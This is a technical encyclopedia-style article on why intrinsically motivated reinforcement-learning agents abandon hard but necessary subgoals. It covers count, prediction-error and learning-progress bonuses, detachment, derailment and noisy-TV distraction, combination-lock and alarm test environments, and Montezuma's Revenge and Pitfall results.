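# When intrinsically motivated agents abandon hard but necessary subgoals

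## How intrinsic rewards work and how an agent can lose a necessary step

Intrinsic motivation is a family of machine-learning methods for getting a program to explore. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When the task itself rarely gives any, designers add a second reward for reaching unfamiliar states, encountering surprises, or improving at something. The term comes from psychology, where it means doing an activity for its own sake, and the first computer versions date from around 1990. Agents with such rewards have explored games that agents without them failed at. Reaching a goal often requires first reaching a hard intermediate state or learning a hard skill, called a necessary subgoal, such as fetching a key from a guarded room before any door will open. A recurring fault of intrinsically motivated agents is that they may reach that room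 several times and then stop going there, long before they have found what lies beyond.

Researchers often say that the agent has abandoned the subgoal when it visits a place or attempts a task less and less often while it could still gain from doing so. The word describes only this behaviour and doesn't imply a decision. Training has changed the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, and a typical agent of this kind has no representation of the subgoal that it could give up.

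### Rewards, returns and why rare rewards are a problem

At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The rule that picks the action, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds 0.37 to the return, and one that is 500 steps away adds 0.007. A distant goal therefore adds little to the return, even when the agent knows how to reach it.

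Extrinsic reward comes from the task itself, such as game points, and is called sparse when it is rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. Training can strengthen only actions that have led to reward, so it has nothing to strengthen until the agent first reaches the exit. Suppose that takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. Random play will succeed about once in 4²⁰ (roughly a trillion) tries. Rewards can also be misleading. Small penalties near the start, for example, may teach an agent to stand still. Tasks with rewards this rare or misleading are called hard-exploration problems.

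An intrinsic reward fills the gap. The designer computes it from the agent's own history and adds it to whatever the task pays:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

Here β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that either part can have a weight of zero, so an agent can train on intrinsic reward alone. They also distinguish extrinsic reward, which is a fixed function of the environment, from intrinsic reward, which depends on what the agent has already experienced. The same room can therefore give a large intrinsic reward early in training and almost none later, even if the room hasn't changed.

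### Three ways to compute the bonus

The simplest intrinsic reward is a novelty bonus based on counting. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, then

r_int(s) = 1/√N(s).

A count-based bonus equals 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the use of this bonus to an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008. Uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as samples accumulate, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to find out. In a video game, though, nearly every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so a plain count would hardly ever rise above one. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this problem with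 a pseudo-count. A model assigns a probability to the current screen, trains on it once, and then assigns a probability again. A large increase in probability means that the screen was unfamiliar.

A prediction-error bonus needs no counts. A second network predicts the next state, and the agent receives a reward as large as the network's miss:

r_int = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖².

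This bonus also fades in familiar territory, but only as fast as the network learns, which may be much slower than the visits accumulate.

Learning progress is the change in that error. In its barest form,

r_int = error before learning − error after learning.

If the reward is the drop in prediction error, a situation where the error falls from 0.9 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.5. One where the error stays at 0.9 gives no reward, although a prediction-error bonus would keep giving 0.9. The idea goes back to *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), which added a second module to estimate how reliable the agent's predictions were and rewarded the agent for changes in that estimate. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly regular, the predictor's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster with this method than with random search.

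How to do the subtraction is less obvious than it looks. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, describe a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops steeply, and it has learned nothing. Schmidhuber's formula avoids the trap by measuring the error twice on the same situation, just before and just after the predictor updates. Oudeyer and Kaplan's own formula groups similar situations into a region R and compares the average error there at two times:

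r_int = ⟨E_R(t − θ)⟩ − ⟨E_R(t)⟩,

where θ is the delay between the two averages. They apply the same subtraction to skills. In place of prediction error it takes the distance between the goal that the robot set itself and the result it got, and the reward then measures progress in competence.

### Detachment: a frontier that no longer pays

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2019) calls intrinsic reward "nearly always a consumable resource" because each visit to a place uses up some of the reward for novelty there. In the paper's example, an agent starts every episode between the entrances to two mazes. It happens to go west first, and the bonus leads it to learn its way through half of the western maze. Then random variation in its actions takes it east, where everything is new, and it explores the eastern maze to the end.

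For example, the explored part of the western maze might be a corridor of 50 cells, each visited 10,000 times except the one at the far end, which has been visited only 4 times. That last cell is the agent's frontier, a state it has reached but not yet explored beyond. The count bonus is now 0.01 for each of the other corridor cells, but it would be 0.5 for the frontier cell and 1 for each unvisited cell beyond it. In the eastern maze, the bonus has also fallen to about 0.01 per cell.

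An agent that still knew how to follow the corridor would go back to it. Discounted over 50 steps at γ = 0.99, the reward of 0.5 at the frontier is still worth 0.30 at the entrance, on top of the 0.01 per step that the agent collects wherever it walks. But neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they train on new data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. After a long time in the east, the network may no longer produce the moves that the corridor requires. The agent then has to relearn the corridor from scratch, and each cell it relearns gives a reward of 0.01, the same as any step in the east. On the first pass, each new cell gave a reward of 1, so the agent learned the corridor one step at a time.

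The agent might still succeed by chance. In an open corridor, a random walk from the entrance takes about 2,500 steps on average to cover 50 cells. If each cell instead requires the one right move out of four, and a wrong move ends the episode, an agent moving at random needs something like 10³⁰ tries.

Ecoffet and colleagues named this failure detachment. Their later paper, *First return, then explore* (2021), defines it as "losing track of interesting areas to explore from", and explains that the algorithm stops trying to visit those areas too early. This definition covers any premature end to the visits, even when the agent has found higher rewards elsewhere. For diagnosis, it is more useful to limit the term to cases where the bonus along the route has run out and the policy can no longer follow the route, because an agent with only one of these problems would still have some way to return.

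One fix is to let the bonus grow back. In Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990, the bonus rose with the time since the last visit, and *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) cites it as an intrinsic reward that addresses the concern. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the agent could relearn the corridor, drift off and forget it again, endlessly, but they report no experiment that tests this. The risk seems real, but "endlessly" seems too strong, since every cycle also gives the agent another chance to get past the frontier before it drifts off. Another fix is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the network keeps training. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that this could work in theory, but expect that the buffer would have to be very large, which would make training unstable. Their own algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an explicit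 archive of states and the ways to reach them.

Rewarding learning progress instead of novelty does not remove the problem. Bellemare and colleagues prove that information gain, a common measure of learning progress, is at most 1/N, where N is their pseudo-count. After 10,000 visits that is no more than 0.0001, a hundredth of the count bonus at that point. They combine this bound with an earlier result by Kolter and Ng to conclude that an agent whose bonus shrinks this fast explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

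The two mazes are a thought experiment, and detachment is the 2019 paper's hypothesis for why agents with intrinsic rewards had done badly on two Atari games. The arithmetic shows that the failure can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Derailment: failing to get back

An agent can fail to return to a known state even when it still has an incentive to go there and knows the route, because exploratory actions disturb its progress. This is called derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that intrinsically motivated agents explore in two layers. The intrinsic bonus draws the policy back towards states that gave high intrinsic rewards. A cruder mechanism, such as taking a fixed share of random actions or adding noise to the network's parameters, finds those states in the first place. This second mechanism stays active while the agent is trying to return. If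 each step has a 5% chance of a random action that spoils the attempt, the agent completes a 20-step route 36% of the time and a 100-step route 0.6% of the time.

Making the agent's actions less random helps it reach a state that requires precise actions, but it then explores little from there. Starting with high randomness and lowering it during training has the same problem, because the agent can reach such a state only once the randomness is low. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that a network would learn by itself to act predictably in familiar states and more randomly in new ones, since deep networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike anything in their training. The usual correction is an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied, but it applies along the whole route, so the added randomness again interferes with reaching the state.

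### Noise and other rival rewards

An agent that can follow a sound route sometimes leaves it for a larger reward, which can come from the task itself. With a bonus weight of β = 0.05, the value Bellemare and colleagues used in their Atari experiments, a frontier bonus of 0.5 adds 0.025 to the total reward, which is less than the agent gets from any loop that yields a game point per lap.

Randomness is the best-known distraction that can draw an agent away from a necessary step. Schmidhuber described the problem in 1991. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the errors there never go away. Later researchers called this the "noisy-TV problem", after the example of a television showing static. A fair coin has the same effect. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error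 of 0.25 on every toss. A learnable event may also start with an error of 0.25, but that error falls towards zero with practice, so the coin eventually gives the agent more reward.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze and let it change channel at random when the agent took an action. Learning slowed drastically, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes reached the maze's reward consistently, so this kind of noise can delay an agent greatly without trapping it permanently. Count-based bonuses can fail too, because if every frame of static registers as a new state, N is 1 each time and the bonus stays at its maximum. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to bonuses that mix uncertainty that more data would reduce with uncertainty that no amount of data would reduce. Such a bonus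 is not guaranteed to fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings.

A learning-progress reward is zero for the coin, because the prediction error stays at 0.25. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) lists learning progress as the first solution proposed. Hou and colleagues tested a modern version. One network predicts the next observation, another predicts what the first network's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is the difference between that estimate and the current error. In one test, they used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car moves in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited, first in the plain environment and then with an extra action that replaced the observation with random numbers.

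| Intrinsic reward | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, learning progress ranked below four of its six competitors. With noise it ranked first, but each figure comes from only five runs, and its narrow lead over the disagreement method is well within the spread between runs. The prediction-error agent's collapse is far too large for that spread to explain.

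### Tasks on which nothing improves yet

An agent that ignores noise because it offers no learning progress can ignore a necessary skill for the same reason. One principle in Schmidhuber's paper is that little training time should go to parts of the world "where the expectation of future improvement of the world model is low". That describes the coin, but also a necessary skill that the agent has not begun to master. Suppose the only measure is pass or fail, and the agent fails its first 200 attempts. Its success rate stays at 0, so its learning progress is 0 − 0 = 0. A task that it always solves also scores 0, because 1 − 1 = 0. This measure doesn't distinguish between an impossible task, a finished one and one just out of reach, so an agent that maximises progress will practise something else.

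Often that is what a designer wants. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put a robot rewarded for learning progress on a baby's play mat. The robot first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. This kind of reward becomes a problem when no series of easier tasks leads up to the necessary one.

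Whether an agent appears to make progress also depends on how progress is measured. Oudeyer and Kaplan's competence formula uses the distance between goal and result, so a robot arm that misses a cup by 30 centimetres and later by 20 has made progress. A pass-or-fail score counts both attempts as failures. It also needs many attempts to detect a low success rate. An agent with a true success rate of one in a thousand has an 82% chance of failing 200 times in a row. A measured lack of progress can therefore mean that the agent is learning nothing or that the measurement is too coarse to tell.

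### Telling the causes apart

All four causes can produce the same curve, in which the number of visits or attempts stays low or falls towards zero. The causes differ in their other signs and in which changes should make the agent return to the step.

| Cause | What else the training record should show | What should bring the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | The agent used to reach the place and can no longer find the way | Starting it at the frontier, or storing the route |
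| Derailment | It keeps setting out and seldom arrives | Removing random actions on the way there |
| A rival reward | It can still get there when tested, but spends its time elsewhere | Taking away the noise or the easy points, or changing β |
| No measurable progress | It has never succeeded, and practice has moved to other tasks | A finer measure of partial success, or easier versions of the task |

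One cause can also lead to another. An agent that derails on most trips reaches the subgoal too rarely to register a success. If its reward is learning progress, that reward stays at zero and the agent shifts its practice to other tasks. After enough training on those, the network may forget even the part of the route it had learned. The training record then looks like detachment, although a few random actions in the wrong place started the problem.

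## Two small test environments: a two-branch lock and an alarm

In most environments nobody can calculate the best behaviour, so when an agent neglects a step, it is hard to tell whether it learned badly or its reward made another behaviour better. The designers of small artificial environments know every rule and can calculate the best policies. Two such environments illustrate one cause each. In a pair of combination locks, an agent with a prediction-error bonus often misses the lock with the larger reward, although opening it is the better policy under the agent's own reward. In a machine with an alarm, several common intrinsic rewards make skipping the one informative action the best policy, so even a perfect learner would skip it.

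### The two-branch lock

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tested agents on the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock. Every episode begins in the same start state with ten possible actions, five of which lead to one lock and five to the other. Each lock is a chain of H levels. At each level, one of ten actions takes the agent to the next level, and the correct action differs between levels. The other nine lead to a dead state, which the agent cannot leave until the episode ends. Each level also has two good states, and the agent lands in one of them at random, so it cannot rely on an action always having the same result.

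Each step to a good state carries a penalty of 1/H, while a step to a dead state carries none. The reward at the end is 5 for one lock and 2 for the other, and nothing at the start shows which is which. The penalties along a complete chain add up to 1, so the return is 4 for the better lock, 1 for the other, and about 0 for entering a dead state early.

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance that random actions open a lock with H levels at 10⁻ᴴ. That is one in 100 for two levels, one in 100,000 for five, and one in 10¹⁵ for fifteen. A computer running a million episodes per second would need about 32 years on average to open the fifteen-level lock once.

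Training can make these odds worse. At every level, the correct action is the only one of the ten with an immediate penalty, so an agent that has never opened a lock learns to avoid the correct actions. If its chance of choosing correctly at each level falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, its chance of opening a five-level lock falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion.

### One lock open, the other forgotten

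The simplest agent had no intrinsic reward and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that adjusts the policy a little after each batch of new episodes. The second agent combined PPO with a bonus from random network distillation (RND). In RND, a fixed network with random weights converts each state into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error. The third agent used Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG), which keeps a collection of its earlier policies. Agarwal and colleagues ran each agent with 20 random seeds and counted the runs that succeeded.

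| Agent | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain PPO solved only the shortest lock, where random actions find the reward often enough. On longer locks it learned to go to the dead state.

The RND figures are more informative. Success doesn't fall between five levels and fifteen, which suggests that the length of the chain isn't the obstacle. With 20 runs per figure, 40%, 50% and 55% are all compatible with a true success rate of 50%. That is the rate one would expect if the agent always reaches the end of one lock, which is the better one half the time, and never opens the other. On the two-level lock, the agent probably opened both in some runs, since a 50% success rate would give 15 or more successes in 20 runs only about 2% of the time.

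A map of the agent's visits during one training run fits this reading. The agent explored one chain to the end, its policy soon became almost deterministic, and it stopped going to the other chain. PPO learns only from recent episodes, so once the first action nearly always leads to the same lock, the other lock supplies no data and its bonus has no effect on training, however large it would be. This is detachment in the broad sense of losing track of a promising area. It happens because training has removed the randomness that used to take the agent into the other lock, not because the agent has forgotten a long route, since a single action leads there.

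The lower prize may also contribute as a competing reward. An agent that has opened the 2-point lock earns 1 per episode there, while its first trips into the other lock earn zero or negative task reward. Agarwal and colleagues gave the RND bonus a weight of 1,000 after trying six values, which makes this explanation less likely. Repeating the runs without the 2-point prize would show whether it contributes.

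### How a store of earlier policies prevents the forgetting

PC-PG works in rounds. On the lock, Agarwal and colleagues used a version that first explores without any task reward:

1. The algorithm begins with a random policy and puts a copy in the store, which they call the policy cover.
2. It runs the newest policy, adds the visited states to its records, and computes a bonus from all the records so far. In an environment small enough for a table of states and actions, this bonus is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of visits.
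3. It gives every stored policy a weight, choosing the weights so that the mixture covers the states as widely as possible. Redundant policies get little or no weight.
4. It trains a new policy on the bonus. In each training episode, a stored policy acts for a random number of steps between 0 and H − 1, and then the new policy takes over. Only rewards after this handover count. With a probability of 5%, the first action after the handover is random.
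5. It adds the new policy to the store and goes back to step 2.

After the last round, the algorithm trains a final policy in the same way, but on the task's reward instead of the bonus.

Suppose the newest policy always goes to lock B and has reached its end, while no policy has got past the first level of lock A. The store still contains the original random policy, which enters lock A half the time. Some training episodes therefore start in lock A, where the bonus is now much larger than in lock B. Even if the policy in training always picks a wrong action there, one handover in 200 will produce the correct action by chance (5% × 1/10). The bonus at the next level then strengthens that action. The resulting policy goes into the store, so later episodes can start one level further on. Over 15 levels, this takes a few thousand handovers at the frontier, compared with 10¹⁵ complete attempts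 at random.

Later training cannot overwrite a stored policy, because the stored copy no longer changes. The stored policies also choose actions based on the current state, so they can lead the agent back even though chance picks between the two good states at each level. The final policy starts training in both locks, finds both prizes, and can learn that one lock is worth 4 and the other 1 from the start state.

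Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the number of samples PC-PG needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the environment is small enough to represent in a table or has a certain linear structure. With ordinary policy optimisation, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the store. PC-PG explored the lock without task reward, while the RND agent pursued the bonus and the prizes together. PC-PG also calculated its bonus from complete records, whereas RND relies on a network that may forget. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) found that RND's bonus for old scenes in the Atari game Jamesbond rose again late in training.

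Two further experiments by Agarwal and colleagues address the first of these differences. In a maze where neither agent received any task reward, PC-PG visited clearly more of the locations than PPO with RND. In a version of Mountain Car where both agents combined bonus and task reward, PC-PG found a good policy with all five seeds, while RND succeeded with only some. So PC-PG's advantage doesn't depend on exploring without task reward, although neither environment has a second lock for the agent to forget.

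### Other agents on similar locks

RND can also fail on a lock with only one branch. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a single lock with 100 levels and noisy observations. After 20 million frames, the RND agent had reached level 46 on average and level 58 in its best run. With an alternative bonus, based on predicting random features of the observations summed over several future steps, the agent reached the end with all ten seeds. Ramesh and colleagues explain that the future becomes very predictable once the agent is in the dead state, so a bonus for uncertainty about the future favours staying on the chain. RND's bonus depends only on the current observation. Length may therefore matter, even though the success rate was flat between five and fifteen levels.

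Changing the bonus may also help with the forgetting itself. *MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a bonus proportional to 1/√(N·B), where N counts all visits to a state and action and B counts only recent ones. If the agent has tried an action 10,000 times, the bonus is 0.0003 when 1,000 of those visits were recent and 0.01 when only one was. An area the agent has stopped visiting becomes attractive again, without any stored policies. On a two-branch lock, this bonus did better than a plain count bonus with three different learning algorithms. Zhang and colleagues say only that it "may alleviate" detachment and forgetting. Their caution seems right, because the lock was small enough for tables, which don't overwrite old entries when the agent learns something elsewhere.

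An agent can also do badly on a lock simply because information about the reward reaches its early decisions too slowly. *ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) tested agents on a two-branch lock with five actions and five steps per episode. The agents had no separate exploration bonus and explored using randomised, optimistic estimates of each action's value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, the existing algorithm scored 9.5. Updating its estimates backwards from the end of each episode, using new information sooner, and starting from less inflated estimates together raised the score to 78.8.

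A better learner can fix all these agents' failures, because the best policy under the task's reward opens the better lock.

### An alarm that may never ring

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly, leaving out learning.

In their main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, at a time the agent can't know in advance, or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then switches off the machine's display. Play mode leaves the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. When on, the display shows a digit, which the agent controls with two buttons, and one of two colours, chosen by a fair coin. The agent knows these rules from the start,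 so it can't learn anything from the display. In both modes, every second observation shows whether the alarm is ringing.

Viteri and colleagues ask whether the record of one policy can be used to imitate the record of the other. An agent that inspected can convincingly imitate a play record by copying its own alarm observations and filling in the display with button presses and coin tosses. An agent that played can't imitate an inspection record in the same way, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error in imitating an inspection record is (1 − s)/2, so an agent that never inspects has an error of 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

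This error is the worst case, and the average case looks much milder. For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that chose play would put the chance of a later ring at about 0.1%, so it would be almost certain of the answer without having inspected. Skipping inspection is a serious loss only for someone who needs evidence that holds in every possible world, including one where the alarm rings extremely late.

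### Why three common rewards favour play

A count-based bonus gives the agent 1/√(N + 1) for each observation, where N is the number of times it has already seen that observation. The four possible observations are the combinations of digit and colour. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, so the bonuses over 10,000 steps add up to about 200. With the display on, an agent that keeps pressing one button sees the blank about half the time and two other observations about a quarter of the time each. Its bonuses add up to about 340 because spreading the visits keeps each count lower. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

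A surprise bonus, measured in bits, is larger for observations the agent considered less likely. At startup, inspecting gives an answer with a random colour, which is one of four equally likely observations, and playing also shows one of four at random. Both earn exactly 2 bits, so the bonus does not favour the useful answer over the meaningless one. After that, the playing agent gets another bit from the coin toss for the colour each time it sees the display, while the inspecting agent gets nothing from its blank display. This is a noisy-TV problem that no amount of training would fix. The result holds for every discount factor below 1.

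Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe. With the display on, the agent can choose between two digits, which gives it one bit of empowerment at every second step. Inspecting permanently removes that control. The average reward is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, so the best policies again never inspect.

Viteri and colleagues find similar losses for three other objectives in separate examples with three to five states. One of these objectives favours varied actions and unpredictable transitions, and its best policy takes the informative action only a third of the time.

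### Rewards for changes in belief

The alternative is to reward the agent for changes in its beliefs about which world it is in. The display then gives no reward, because its coin tosses are equally likely in every world. Viteri and colleagues test four such rewards. Information gain measures the change in bits, the Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities, and the other two use the absolute changes and the Hellinger distance. In the alarm environment, all four favour inspection for any discount factor below 1.

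For information gain and the Brier reward, this success depends on valuing early rewards more or on counting rewards only up to a fixed time. Without either, every policy earns the same total, which is 2 bits for information gain. Inspecting gives the agent part of the information at once, but an agent that plays and keeps watching the alarm eventually gains just as much.

The absolute and Hellinger rewards have a different weakness. In a second example, the world consists of four unknown bits. One action reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one after the other and never the fourth. The total rewards without discounting are:

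| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two give more reward for several small changes of belief than for one large change, so they favour the action that reveals less. This holds for any discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

Information gain and the Brier reward have a general guarantee. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another earns a higher undiscounted total. With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee needs further conditions. Roughly, any infinite sequence of possible worlds must contain some that get closer and closer to a world that is also possible. The alarm environment violates this condition. As the delay grows, its worlds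 approach one in which inspection indicates that an alarm will sound but it never does, and that world is not among the possible ones.

These results support rewarding learning progress, with a qualification about what is being learned. Compression progress, a version of the idea that Schmidhuber developed, rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past observations. Viteri and colleagues consider a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world, the other tosses a coin once, and in either case the machine then repeats the result forever. The two kinds of record look alike on average, so a compressor without information about which button is which must score them alike. Under one of the two possible wirings, an optimal policy therefore presses the coin button. An agent rewarded for learning progress may get no reward from watching a coin tossed repeatedly,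 but still be rewarded for learning the result of a single toss.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement in exploration, but no general algorithm can compute it for every policy. Approximations to this score did fairly well in 22 small test problems. Each method had five steps to gather enough evidence to imitate the records of six reference policies, which had taken three steps each, with an error of at most 0.02. The better approximation succeeded in 16 problems, the Brier reward in 10, information gain in 8, the count bonus in 5 and random actions in 4. The ranking at the top is uncertain because they designed this analysis after looking at the problems, and a similar score never beat the Brier reward in an earlier test.

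### Learning faults and incentive faults

The RND agent has a learning fault on the lock because it fails to find behaviour that would earn it more reward. The better lock gives a reward of 4 instead of 1, and the unexplored levels would also have earned a bonus. Storing policies, using a bonus that recovers over time, or updating faster can therefore help without changing the task. The alarm produces an incentive fault because the best policies under the agent's reward skip the informative inspection step. Improving the learner only makes it skip that step more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward.

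Of the four causes in the previous section, detachment and derailment are learning faults, and a rival reward is usually an incentive fault. A lack of measurable progress can be either. An agent that looks far enough ahead might practise a skill through a long unrewarded period to reach the progress that follows, while an agent that responds only to recent progress will not. But if that progress is too small or too distant, even the far-sighted agent would do better to practise something else.

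The alarm is a weak model of an abandoned subgoal in other respects. Inspecting is easy because it takes one action, is available from the start and always works. No later goal depends on it, and since the results concern perfect policies, not trained agents, the agent never visits the step for a while and then stops. The lock does contain hard steps, each necessary for the next, and a learner that stops trying. But nine out of ten of its actions are fatal by design, so its success rates don't show how common such forgetting is elsewhere. Neither environment has a step that is both hard to complete and unprofitable under the agent's reward. With such a step, fixing only one of the two problems would leave the agent stuck.

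## Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall under novelty and prediction-error bonuses

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are Atari 2600 games from the early 1980s. Both require steps that are hard to complete and bring little or no immediate reward. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers used the two games as standard hard tests for novelty and prediction-error bonuses. Agents with these bonuses became much better at Montezuma's Revenge but seldom finished its first level, because they used up keys they needed later. They scored nothing on Pitfall under the usual test conditions.

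### What each game demands

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues estimate in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that an agent acting at random finds this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

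In Pitfall, the player runs and swings through a jungle of 255 screens looking for 32 treasures, worth 112,000 points in total. Holes and rolling logs take points away. An agent that has never found a treasure therefore does best by avoiding these hazards, which gives a score of 0.

Researchers usually test agents on these games with sticky actions, which means each step has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the one it just chose. The games have no other randomness, so without this rule an agent could succeed by memorising one sequence of button presses.

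### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues made the first large advance on Montezuma's Revenge in 2016 with their pseudo-counts. The model behind these counts shrinks the screen to 42 × 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours. Multiplying the pixel probabilities gives the probability of the whole screen, which is ρ before the model trains on that screen and ρ′ afterwards. If the model simply counted screens, ρ would be N/n after N sightings among n screens, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

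N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, a screen whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.010989 has a pseudo-count of 10, and one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 has a pseudo-count of 0.1. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, so the first screen would earn 0.016 and the second 0.15.

Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the value of each action and learns from a store of past experience. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the agent without it had seen only two. The average score with the bonus was 3,439 after 100 million frames, and the best run consistently reached 6,600.

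The bonus depended on other parts of the agent to work well. Bellemare and colleagues mixed the rewards that actually followed each action into the agent's value estimates. When they left this out, the agent still explored more than an agent with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. Small details of the set-up also had large effects. With a different learning algorithm, the average score was 1,127 when an episode lasted until the game was over and 143 when it ended at each lost life.

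### Random Network Distillation

Prediction-error bonuses don't require a probability model of the screen, but the plain version fails in these games. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on its errors in predicting the next screen, and in Montezuma's Revenge it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The doorway acts as a noisy television because the sticky actions make it impossible to predict which room an agent about to cross will be in one step later. If the new room counts as 1 and the old one as 0, and the agent crosses with a probability of 75%, the best prediction is 0.75, and the squared error averages 0.19 however often the agent tries.

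RND, the bonus used on the combination lock, avoids this trap because its second network predicts the fixed network's output for a screen it receives as input. The same screen always produces the same output, so the prediction error falls with training.

Burda and colleagues also counted future bonuses beyond the end of a game, but counted task rewards only until the game ended. A difficult jump towards an unexplored room often ends the game. If the end of the game cut off future bonuses, the agent would learn to avoid the jump. In runs without task reward, agents found more rooms when bonuses counted across games.

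The scores below are averages measured with sticky actions. The three PPO agents trained on about 2 billion frames, and the DQN agent on 100 million.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 | not given |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with next-screen prediction error | 400 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

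RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. However, its average score of 8,152 was well short of the about 14,000 points an agent gets for completing the first level.

### Keeping keys for later doors

The last room of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The agent must therefore save two keys for the end, which leaves two for the other four doors. Those doors are easier to find, and opening them gives points immediately.

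Keeping two keys is an unusual subgoal because the agent has to pass up a reward it can already collect rather than reach a new place. Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but finished the level only occasionally. A group of runs with 1.6 billion frames of training averaged 7,570 points. One of them visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once, with a score of 17,500.

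Burda and colleagues say that the bonus for saving keys would have to make up for the points lost by leaving the early doors shut. They conclude from the agent's behaviour that the bonus is too small to encourage saving keys, and that the agent "only stumbles upon it rarely". They think RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long time.

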